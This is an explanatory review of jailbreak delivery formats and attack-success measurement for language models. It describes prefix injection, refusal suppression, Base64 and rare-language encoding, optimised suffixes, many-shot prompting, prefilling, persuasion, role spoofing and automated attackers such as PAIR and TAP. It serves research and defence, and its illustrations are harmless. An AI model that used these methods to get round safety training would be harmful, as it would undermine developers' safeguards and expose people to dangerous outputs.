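# How jailbreak requests are delivered to language models: single prompts, optimised suffixes, many-shot prompts and multi-turn conversations

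## The four delivery formats and how success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give a response its safety training taught it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This procedure doesn't distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so developers train the model further before they release it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) name the two usual methods in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from curated example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns from a reward based on which answers people prefer.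 One result of this training is refusal, a reply that declines to do what the user asked.

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak makes refusal less likely. The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the user, unlike in prompt injection, a related attack in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email.

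An attacker can vary both the wording of a harmful request and its delivery format, the form in which the request reaches the model. The request may arrive as a plain question, with a machine-optimised string attached, after hundreds of example dialogues, or in parts over several turns of a conversation.

### What a chat model receives

A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as a single stream of tokens. A set of formatting rules called the chat template joins the messages in order and marks where each one begins and ends and who sent it (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, 2026). The label for the sender is called the role. "User" and "assistant" are the two sides of the chat, "system" marks the developer's standing instructions, and "tool" marks the output of programs the model has called. The model's input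 therefore contains much more than the user sees, as *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. When the user sends a new message, the template formats it together with the whole history (*MetaBreak*, 2025), so every reply depends on the full transcript up to that point.

The context window limits how long this stream can be. Anil, Durmus and colleagues report in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that it grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. Attacks that need a novel-length prompt were impossible before that growth.

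Modern templates mark message boundaries with special tokens that users cannot type. If someone types the characters that spell such a marker, the software breaks them into ordinary text tokens. In principle, then, a real conversation and a fake one are quite different inputs to the model. If a user pastes in a script where an "assistant" answers one question after another, the model receives the whole script as one user message. In a real conversation, the model produced the assistant's messages itself, and special tokens separate them from the user's.

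In practice, models don't reliably distinguish real user messages from forged ones. Edelman and colleagues placed forged user messages inside tool output during everyday tasks such as email and calendar management. The models carried out the forged requests more than 95% of the time, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. Further tests indicated that models infer the sender partly from how a passage reads and partly from formatting that resembles the real markers. All these tests used prompt injection with harmless tasks, so they don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed, but they suggest why a pasted dialogue could influence a model.

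A third case falls between the real conversation and the pasted one. Programmers who use a model through an application programming interface (API) send the message history with each request and can often write the assistant's replies in it as well. These fake replies then carry genuine role markers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists editing earlier assistant replies among the things that API access may allow and an ordinary chat window does not.

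### One request, four formats

A harmless example can stand in for a forbidden request. A bookshop trains its chatbot never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel, and a customer wants to know who it is.

In a direct request, the customer asks outright who did it. They can also reword the question, for example as a line in a play or in another language, but it is still one readable message.

An adversarial suffix is a short string added after the user's question. An optimisation algorithm chooses the string to make the model more likely to open its reply with agreement. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, which leaves the user's original query intact and changes only the added tokens.

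A many-shot attack puts the question at the end of one very long prompt. The rest of the prompt consists of invented exchanges, called "shots", for example 200 in which an assistant reveals the endings of other novels. The attack relies on in-context learning, which *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes as behaviour that a model picks up from patterns in its prompt. The attack does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

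In a multi-turn attack, later messages build on earlier replies. The customer starts with the setting of the novel, moves on to the suspects, asks whose alibi is weakest, and then asks the chatbot to expand on something it has just said. One variant is task splitting, in which the customer asks who survives, who leaves town and who inherits, perhaps in separate chats, and works out the culprit from the answers. The terminology is not settled. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) uses its title phrase for a conversation with a different question in each turn, which is neither a many-shot attack nor a gradual approach to one goal.

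| Format | Messages | Prompt length | Access needed | Main cost to the attacker | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | One | A sentence or two | Any chat window | Almost nothing | Plain |
| Adversarial suffix | One | The request plus a short string | Usually some model's weights to compute the string; a chat window to send it | Computation | Usually gibberish |
| Many-shot attack | One | Up to tens of thousands of tokens | An API, in the standard form | Hundreds of examples and a long prompt to pay for | Readable, but conspicuously long |
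| Multi-turn attack | Several | Short messages, growing transcript | Any chat window | Time, whether a person's or an attacking model's | Like ordinary conversation |

The access column uses the terms white-box and black-box. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who can see some or all of the model's weights, gradients (which show how a small change to the input would alter the output) and intermediate activations. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Some APIs fall in between because they also report the probabilities of output tokens.

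The formats are hard to rank by the effort they require because studies report it in different units, such as queries, tokens and minutes. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put the suffix search at around 256,000 queries for each harmful request, though an attacker can reuse a suffix that works. Anil and colleagues sent many-shot prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens and used a model without harmlessness training to write the examples. In the study by Li and colleagues, professional testers needed between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average for a successful conversation, depending on the defence.

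A suffix's readability matters mainly because defensive software can reject text that is too improbable to be normal writing. Early suffixes easily fail this check. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, describe later search methods that produce readable suffixes to pass it.

### Content, format and search method

Discussions of jailbreaks often do not distinguish between the content of a request, the format that delivers it and how the attacker found the prompt.

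*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, distinguishes the kind of harm, called a hazard, from the mechanism used to elicit it, called an attack. It compares a model's reply to a "seed prompt", the harmful request in its original form, with the model's reply to a transformed version. Since the underlying goal stays fixed, a change in the rate of unsafe replies is due to the transformation. The benchmark tests various single-turn attacks but no multi-turn conversations.

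An attack's search method is easy to mistake for its delivery format. Chao and colleagues built PAIR, a procedure in which one language model attacks another. The attacking model writes a candidate prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacking model revises its prompt using the whole record so far. PAIR often succeeds within twenty queries. This looks like a long conversation from the attacker's side, but the target answers each candidate in a new chat, "without context or history". PAIR is therefore a single-turn attack, even though it makes many attempts. A person who sends four messages in one chat, each building on the last reply, makes one multi-turn attempt. The distinction depends on what was in the target's context window when it gave the offending reply.

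Published surveys mostly classify attacks by criteria other than delivery format. Peng and colleagues group them by how attackers generate them, so gradual conversations and in-context examples both count as "human-crafted" attacks, while PAIR and suffix search both fall under optimisation. Yi and colleagues divide attacks first by the attacker's access to the model. A label from either scheme can leave the delivery format unclear, since a program can conduct a conversation and a person can write a many-shot prompt by hand.

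### Counting successes

The usual measure is attack success rate (ASR), which commonly means either the share of all attempts that worked or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked. If a tester tries 10 requests 20 times each, and 8 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over 4 requests, the ASR is 4% per attempt and 40% per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because it suggests a count of attacks, while in most papers it is based on a count of requests.

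A 2023 paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings that control how a model draws its tokens, and 31% for the suffix method on the same model. However, its own method was given 392 sampled responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the suffix method was given only one. The gap may partly reflect a better attack, but it is impossible to tell from these two figures.

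So an ASR means little without the attack budget, which is the turns, retries, queries or computation the attacker may use on one request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a method that repeatedly rephrases the request had an ASR of 64% on Vicuna, a small open model, and a fixed science-fiction template had 32%. But the rephrasing method was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the template only one. When both were limited to five, the template won by 66% to 16%. That change also cut the rephrasing method from five starting points to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

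The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Formally, it is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 or 0. The same attack can score very differently depending on how the judge defines success. In the same study, translation into rarely used languages scored 96.0% with a judge that only checks for refusal phrases and 2.7% with one that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing.

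Even a judge with the right definition makes errors, and Chouldechova and colleagues write out the consequence for the case of one response per request:

measured ASR = (hit rate × true ASR) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true ASR))

The hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failures that it labels as successes. If the true ASR is 5%, the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the measured ASR is 14%, and most of the replies counted as successes are failures. If the judge errs more often on one format's replies than on another's, the measured ASRs will show a difference between formats that does not exist.

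An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one on which the attacker developed it. An attack developed on the target model itself is often called a "direct attack" in the literature, which is unrelated to a direct request. A universal attack works across many requests, as when the same suffix works when appended to any question.

### What repeated attempts do to the figures

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another, then the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

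1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

For *p* = 2% and *K* = 50, all 50 attempts fail with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 64% of the time, even though each attempt still has only a 2% chance of success.

Judge errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful jailbreaks will miscount at least one of fifty such replies about 39% of the time.

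Repeating a plain request can be enough to get a harmful response. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023. With one response per request, their stricter judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while one author's informal reading put the figure near 42%. They left temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at the software's default. Results from an old, small model are limited evidence about current ones, but they are a reason to compare any elaborate attack with the plain request repeated equally often.

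The 64% is a poor forecast for a real test, partly because requests differ. Suppose 10 of 100 requests succeed 20% of the time and the other 90 never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but fifty attempts at each request bring the per-request ASR to only about 10%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found similar variation when 159 harmful prompts were tried repeatedly on several leading models. Each individual prompt followed the formula, but the average over prompts rose much more slowly, roughly as a power law, because a minority of prompts had tiny success rates and needed a very large number of attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded within the attempt budget, so there were no such prompts to slow the average. The exact shape of the curve is in dispute, and *Escaping Alignment*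 (2026) argues that it is not a clean power law. On either account, a forecast needs the spread of success rates across requests as well as their mean.

Attempts may also be copies of each other. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gets nearly the same reply. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one arm of their experiment had sent a fixed prompt to a target model at temperature 0, so a hundred recorded attempts amounted to one attempt repeated. They raised the temperature, reran everything, and now recommend counting distinct responses as a check. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that when successful prompts were resent at temperature 0, each tended either to succeed consistently or to fail consistently. At temperature 1, the text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time.

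Attempts are also not independent when later ones build on earlier ones. PAIR uses its earlier failures to write each new prompt, so its twentieth attempt may have a much better chance than its first. In a conversation, an earlier refusal is also part of the input when the model answers the next message. In the procedure of Li and colleagues, a tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and if the result was only partly successful, a second tester started over without seeing the first one's work. Those two attempts are reasonably close to independent, but the messages within each attempt are not, so entering them into the formula as separate attempts would give a meaningless number.

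## Theory: why a change of format can defeat safety training

Changing the wording or format of a request often gets an answer that a plain question doesn't. If the bookshop's chatbot had learned a general rule against naming the culprit, it would refuse however the customer asked. Researchers explain this failure in three main ways: by conflicts and gaps in the model's training, by treating the model as a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved writers, and by where in a reply the safety training takes effect.

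### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails. This distinction is still in use, for instance in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

Competing objectives arise because a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these can conflict. Suppose the customer asks the chatbot to begin its answer with a cheerful promise to reveal the ending. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the chatbot complies. A refusal would be odd text after such an opening, so the model's training on ordinary writing now favours giving the answer. Wei and colleagues call this prefix injection. In a related attack, refusal suppression,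 the user forbids the phrases that refusals normally contain.

Mismatched generalisation happens because a model learns its abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers. For example, large models can read Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A model may be able to answer questions in Base64 without having learned to refuse harmful questions written that way.

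Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming (attacks that developers commission to find weaknesses) and labelled the replies by hand. If competing objectives explain prefix injection, the wording of the required opening should matter. On GPT-4, prefix injection worked for 22% of requests, but for only 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!". Rules against refusal phrases worked for 25%, and the same rules reversed worked for none. The counts are small (22% is seven requests), and prefix injection never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. An attack that combined several techniques from both failure modes worked for 94% of requests on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude, compared with 3% and 0% for the plain requests.

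Mismatched generalisation also implies that a more capable model can be easier to attack. Requests written in Base64 got harmful answers from GPT-4 34% of the time, but from GPT-3.5 Turbo only 3% of the time, mostly because the weaker model couldn't decode them. A safety filter with the same limitation couldn't block a harmful request written in Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

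Training against known attacks protected only against similar ones. Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but for each of the 32 requests at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines compound attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination lies outside its safety training.

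The two failure modes explain reworded single prompts best. Role play mostly exploits competing objectives, while encodings and rare languages exploit mismatched generalisation. Suffixes are harder to classify. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) puts optimised prompts under competing objectives, but safety training is also unlikely to have covered strings of gibberish. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* adds groups for adversarial robustness and mixed attacks. Many-shot prompts are similarly ambiguous, because their examples work against refusal and they are also probably much longer than most safety-training data. Since the same attack can fit either failure mode, the explanation is more useful for inventing attacks than for predicting which will work. Wei and colleagues left the effect of several rounds of conversation as an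 open question.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traced one kind of jailbreak to a small set of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and found a conflict there between continuing the text and refusing. This supports the competing objectives explanation, but only for one type of attack. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) fits mismatched generalisation less well. It followed a continuous path from a harmful request to its jailbreak version and recorded where the model first complied. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B often complied within the first 5% of the path, when the input had hardly changed, while Llama and Gemma models complied further along the path. Such a small change is hard to describe as a region that safety training missed, although most points on a continuous path don't correspond to text that anyone could type.

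### The model as a mixture of writers

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a mathematical argument that a long enough prompt can undo safety training. They treat the model's probability distribution over text, *P*, as a weighted sum of two components:

*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

*P*₋ is an ill-behaved writer, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight on the ill-behaved writer before the model has read any prompt. Safety training makes *α* small. The prompt then works as evidence about who is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the ill-behaved writer after the prompt are:

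*α* / (1 − *α*) × *P*₋(prompt) / *P*₊(prompt)

Suppose *α* is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.5, which makes it about 1.65 times as probable from the ill-behaved writer as from the other. After *n* sentences, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved writer are roughly 0.000001 × e^(0.5*n*). The odds become even when 0.5*n* equals the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, which takes 28 sentences. After 37 sentences, the ill-behaved writer has 99% of the weight. If safety training had made *α* a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about 14 more sentences. Making bad behaviour rarer therefore adds little protection as long as some of it remains.

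The theorem itself uses a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. It guarantees that some prompt brings the model's expected score within *ε* of the ill-behaved writer's level, or below it, with a length in sentences of:

(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

Here *β* is a lower bound on the average log-likelihood ratio per sentence. With the numbers above and *ε* = 0.1, the length is about 35 sentences. If a developer generates 100 replies each time and sends only the best-behaved one, then by the same theory the length increases by only log 100 / 0.5, or about nine sentences.

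The theorem applies to a real model only if the model is such a mixture. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem makes the strong assumptions that one part behaves badly after every possible prompt and that its sentences stay distinguishable from the other part's however long the text becomes. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence one time in a million can always behave badly, but no prompt makes it more likely to do so. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no part of it is consistently bad. The theorem also may not apply to a model that can discount suspicious parts of a prompt or return to good behaviour partway through the text.

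Even where the assumptions hold, the result covers only the next sentence, not a complete, usable answer. The prompt in the proof consists of sentences drawn from the ill-behaved component, which nobody knows how to extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead drew sentences from a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. About three of these sentences made the original model disagreeable, close to the number they had estimated from the theory. That is far fewer than the 28 in the invented example, because a typical sentence from the copy was much stronger evidence. The experiment shows that a prompt can shift a model towards an unpleasant personality as predicted, but not that it can make the model give dangerous instructions.

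Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the Bayesian idea more closely in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small models to suppress a behaviour, then tried to bring it back with examples in the prompt. A formula based on Bayesian updating accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, and it also worked for larger instruction-tuned models. This is good evidence that the formula describes the effect of many examples (in-context learning), but a model can fit the formula without containing two separate writers.

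In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the evidence. An early refusal is typical of the well-behaved writer, so it shifts the odds back toward that writer. If the user in the example writes three sentences per message, the model refuses in two, and each refusing sentence cancels one of the user's, the odds become even only at the 26th message, after 78 sentences from the user instead of 28. Wolf and colleagues proved more generally that the amount of text that guarantees success is larger in a conversation than in a single prompt, and that it grows with the length of the model's replies.

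This doesn't prove that conversations are harder to exploit, because both lengths are upper bounds and a shorter attack may exist in either format. The argument also depends on the model's replies working against the attacker, but they may help the attacker in a gradual attack that avoids refusals.

The mixture account therefore fits long prompts best. It explains suffixes less well, since an ill-behaved writer wouldn't typically produce a short string of gibberish. The formula allows a gibberish string to have a high likelihood ratio, but it gives no reason to expect that such strings exist or that a search will find them.

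### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama 2 7B chat opened its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, without safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its replies were forced to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has learned only to open with a refusal can therefore look almost as safe as one with full safety training.

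To find out whether real models use this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of base and safety-trained models at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model begins a harmful answer half the time and, once started, finishes it 80% of the time. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, the overall rate of completed harmful answers falls from 40% to 0.08%. But anyone who can get the model to start the answer still has an 80% chance of receiving the rest.

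The most direct way to start the model's answer is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the answer's first words. This requires downloaded weights or an API that permits it, so an ordinary chat user can't do it. On Llama 2 7B chat, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer gave an attack success rate of 42.1%, and prefilling 40 tokens gave 57.0%.

A suffix in the user's message can have a similar effect. The search for a suffix aims to make the reply open agreeably, which is enough if safety training hardly affects what follows the opening. Repeated sampling may work for the same reason, since one unusual sample can start without the normal refusal. The explanation plausibly extends to many-shot prompts, whose examples all show an assistant that starts answering at once, but Qi and colleagues did not test them. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that attack text undermined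 safety training less at the end of the user's message than at the start of the reply, and attributes this partly to the special tokens between them.

Safety training mostly affects the first words of a response because people who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, and a model that always refuses at once never gets feedback on what it would have written later. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) added a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. After the first words of a refusal, even a base model predicts the rest with some confidence. Training changes a model most where its predictions are uncertain, so the later tokens contribute little to training. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions, but the probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, so it describes a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete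 Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation.

### The proposed remedy and later tests

Qi and colleagues proposed training on "safety recovery examples", in which a reply starts to answer a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 256 harmful requests, half the time starting the reply with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The ASR for attacks that prefilled five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. For suffix attacks, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. Early tokens therefore matter for suffix attacks, but they probably aren't the whole explanation, since some of these attacks still succeeded.

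Later tests found that the protection weakens as the harmful part of a reply gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled models' replies with up to thousands of tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, models with recovery training refused to continue about 40% of the time, compared with nearly 0% for ordinary models. Despite this improvement, Zhang and colleagues concluded that recovery training only moves the point of failure. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

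Lyu and colleagues let Llama 2 7B chat begin a normal refusal, cut it off at a random point, added a piece of a harmful answer and had the model continue. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after three kinds of further training.

| Further training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 partway through a refusal | 100 partway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
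| Recovery examples, as in Qi and colleagues | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Recovery training protected the model best at the position in the reply that the training had covered. This resembles mismatched generalisation, but within a reply rather than across prompts. Training on refusals that contained harmful text also cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%, though on different requests from those Qi and colleagues used.

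Other methods also extend safety training's effect deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard training, with a similar gain between tokens 20 and 100. Without changing the model's weights, Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's reply into the middle of a harmful one, which often made the model refuse. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state at the marker stopped nearly all harmful replies, even after 2,500 tokens. The internal state evidently still encodes that the text is harmful, so the shallowness is in how the model uses that information.

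These remedies had not solved the problem for the open-weight models available in early 2026. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models with 23 kinds of prefilled opening, in five versions each. For most of the large recent models, at least one version worked on nearly every request. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, at least one version worked on 75% of requests. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefilled opening. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests, but most of the other large models were much more resistant without prefilling.

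### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations overlap but make different predictions. Only the mixture account predicts how success grows with prompt length. Mismatched generalisation predicts that some attacks will work better on more capable models. Struppek and colleagues found that model size made little difference to how well prefilling worked within most model families. This is consistent with mismatched generalisation, because continuing a given opening takes no special skill.

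Judge errors can also distort a test of these predictions. *Escaping Alignment*, which models repeated attempts with an analogy from physics, includes a blind human audit of 500 replies. For one small Qwen model, people found only 14% of the replies that one automated judge had counted as jailbreaks to be harmful, compared with 79% for another judge. A theory that fits the first judge's labels may therefore mostly describe that judge's errors.

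All three explanations account least well for multi-turn conversations. Shallow safety training can't fully explain why gradual attacks work, because every new reply has its own opening, where the protection is strongest. The earlier turns must make the model less likely to begin with a refusal, and the theory of shallow training doesn't explain how. Task splitting doesn't require any failure to refuse, since the chatbot may be right to answer each separate request.

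## Direct requests and reworded single prompts: refusal tests

The plain harmful request is the baseline for every other format, because an attack only matters if it gets answers that asking directly would not. Models don't refuse all plain requests, and the share they refuse depends heavily on the topic.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested 17 attacks on nine models, from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, using 160 forbidden questions from 16 categories in five companies' usage policies. They also sent the questions without an attack, and on average 42% got a harmful answer. The rate was about 85% in six categories, including political activities, impersonation and adult content. It was about 15% across the other ten, which included illegal activities at 3%. Company policies evidently forbid some things that models rarely refuse, so an attack's success rate on such questions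 includes answers the models would have given without it.

Some attacks succeed less often than the plain question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 17 attacks had an average success rate of 26%, compared with 39% for the plain questions. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards react to the wording of familiar jailbreaks as well as to the question inside them.

A test can avoid the problem by using only requests that models reliably refuse. For the 313 requests in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) kept only those that the major developers' latest models refused, so the baseline for those models is near zero. The older set AdvBench, which many jailbreak papers use, is less varied. For example, 24 of its 520 requests are for instructions on making a bomb.

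### Refusal rates of recent models

In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts, each a single message, against six models. A language model judged the replies, counting a violation when a reply's purpose was to help an attack and it was specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports violations on 44% of prompts for the worst performer, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Every closed frontier model had violations on under 16% of prompts, and the best two on under 1%.

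The prompts behind these figures use 20 different tactics for getting a model to cooperate, so the figures aren't a baseline for plain requests. They do show how much a single message's chance of success depends on the model. A model could also score 0% by refusing every security question, which would mostly hurt the defenders, students and developers who ask most of them. Scale AI therefore also writes four versions of a prompt on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

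The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's older refusal tests as relatively saturated, meaning they have become too easy to be informative. It reports harder tests built from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. To test jailbreaks, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that the new model could also resist attackers it hadn't trained against.

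According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If the tests include prompts written to beat earlier models, they exaggerate the improvement, because those prompts target models like Sol.

Newer models don't always refuse harmful requests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its website improved the results, so the same model can refuse at different rates on the website and through an API.

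### Hand-written rewordings

Role-play prompts ask the model to speak as a character or put the request inside a story. Chu and colleagues tested three prompts that had received the most votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks. One worked on 99% of questions with GPT-3.5 and on none with Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Prompts with a fixed text are easy to train against and to filter. A small classifier called Prompt-Guard reduced the success rate of all three to zero.

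In a claimed-authority prompt, the user claims a legitimate reason to ask, such as a job in security testing. Attackers use such cover stories in practice. Oathout and colleagues have their graders ignore them and score what the message asks for.

Persuasion covers a wider range of appeals, including flattery, logic and social pressure. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one model rewrote each of 50 requests using five persuasion techniques. By their stricter judge, at least one version worked for 100% of the requests on Vicuna, 36% on Qwen3-8B and 22% on Llama 2. The average of 52.7% was the highest of the eight attacks they compared. With a different judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, the average was 6.7%.

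Encoding and translation, the standard cases of mismatched generalisation, only work on models that can read the disguised request. In Chu and colleagues' tests, Base64 worked on 49% of questions with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and on 2% with the much smaller ChatGLM3. Zulu worked on 76% with GPT-4 and 1% with PaLM 2. Vicuna often translated the request instead of answering it. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies that a scoring model had rated most promising and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

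### Does persuasion add anything?

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on persuasion. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. They compared prompts using each of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology with neutral prompts of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in all. A language model graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

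Average compliance rose from 35.3% with the neutral prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Neutral | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
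| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble over a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family member asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

The effect was in the expected direction for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and statistically significant for 19 of them. Commitment had the largest effect, but it takes two turns, so it belongs with multi-turn attacks. For the other six principles, compliance averaged about 34% with the neutral version and 46% with the persuasive one, a gain of about 12 percentage points from rewording a single message.

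The neutral prompts differed from each other by more than that. They asked the same models about the same substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the setting. The neutral version for commitment, at least in the published example, was just the question, and it got 47%. Four of the persuasive prompts (authority, liking, reciprocity and unity) did worse than this, as did the neutral version for authority, which mentioned a stranger instead of a famous chemist. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking of the principles, because the results depended a lot on how they had written each prompt.

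After a pilot, the researchers chose substances that models neither always refused nor always explained, so persuasion could make a difference. The 35% is therefore not a typical refusal baseline, and the experiment can't show whether persuasion works on requests that models refuse every time. Their preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found a larger effect, from 33.4% to 72.1%, but it used an older, smaller model and included a much milder request, to insult the user.

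### Letting a second model do the rewording

PAIR, the 2023 method in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each scored reply, automates this kind of rewriting. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) appeared later that year and explores several revisions at once. Both are single-turn attacks. In the bookshop example, TAP's attacking model might draft four ways of asking for the culprit. An evaluator discards one that asks about the author's life instead. The other three go to the chatbot in separate chats, the evaluator scores the replies, and the attacking model writes new variations on the prompt that scored best.

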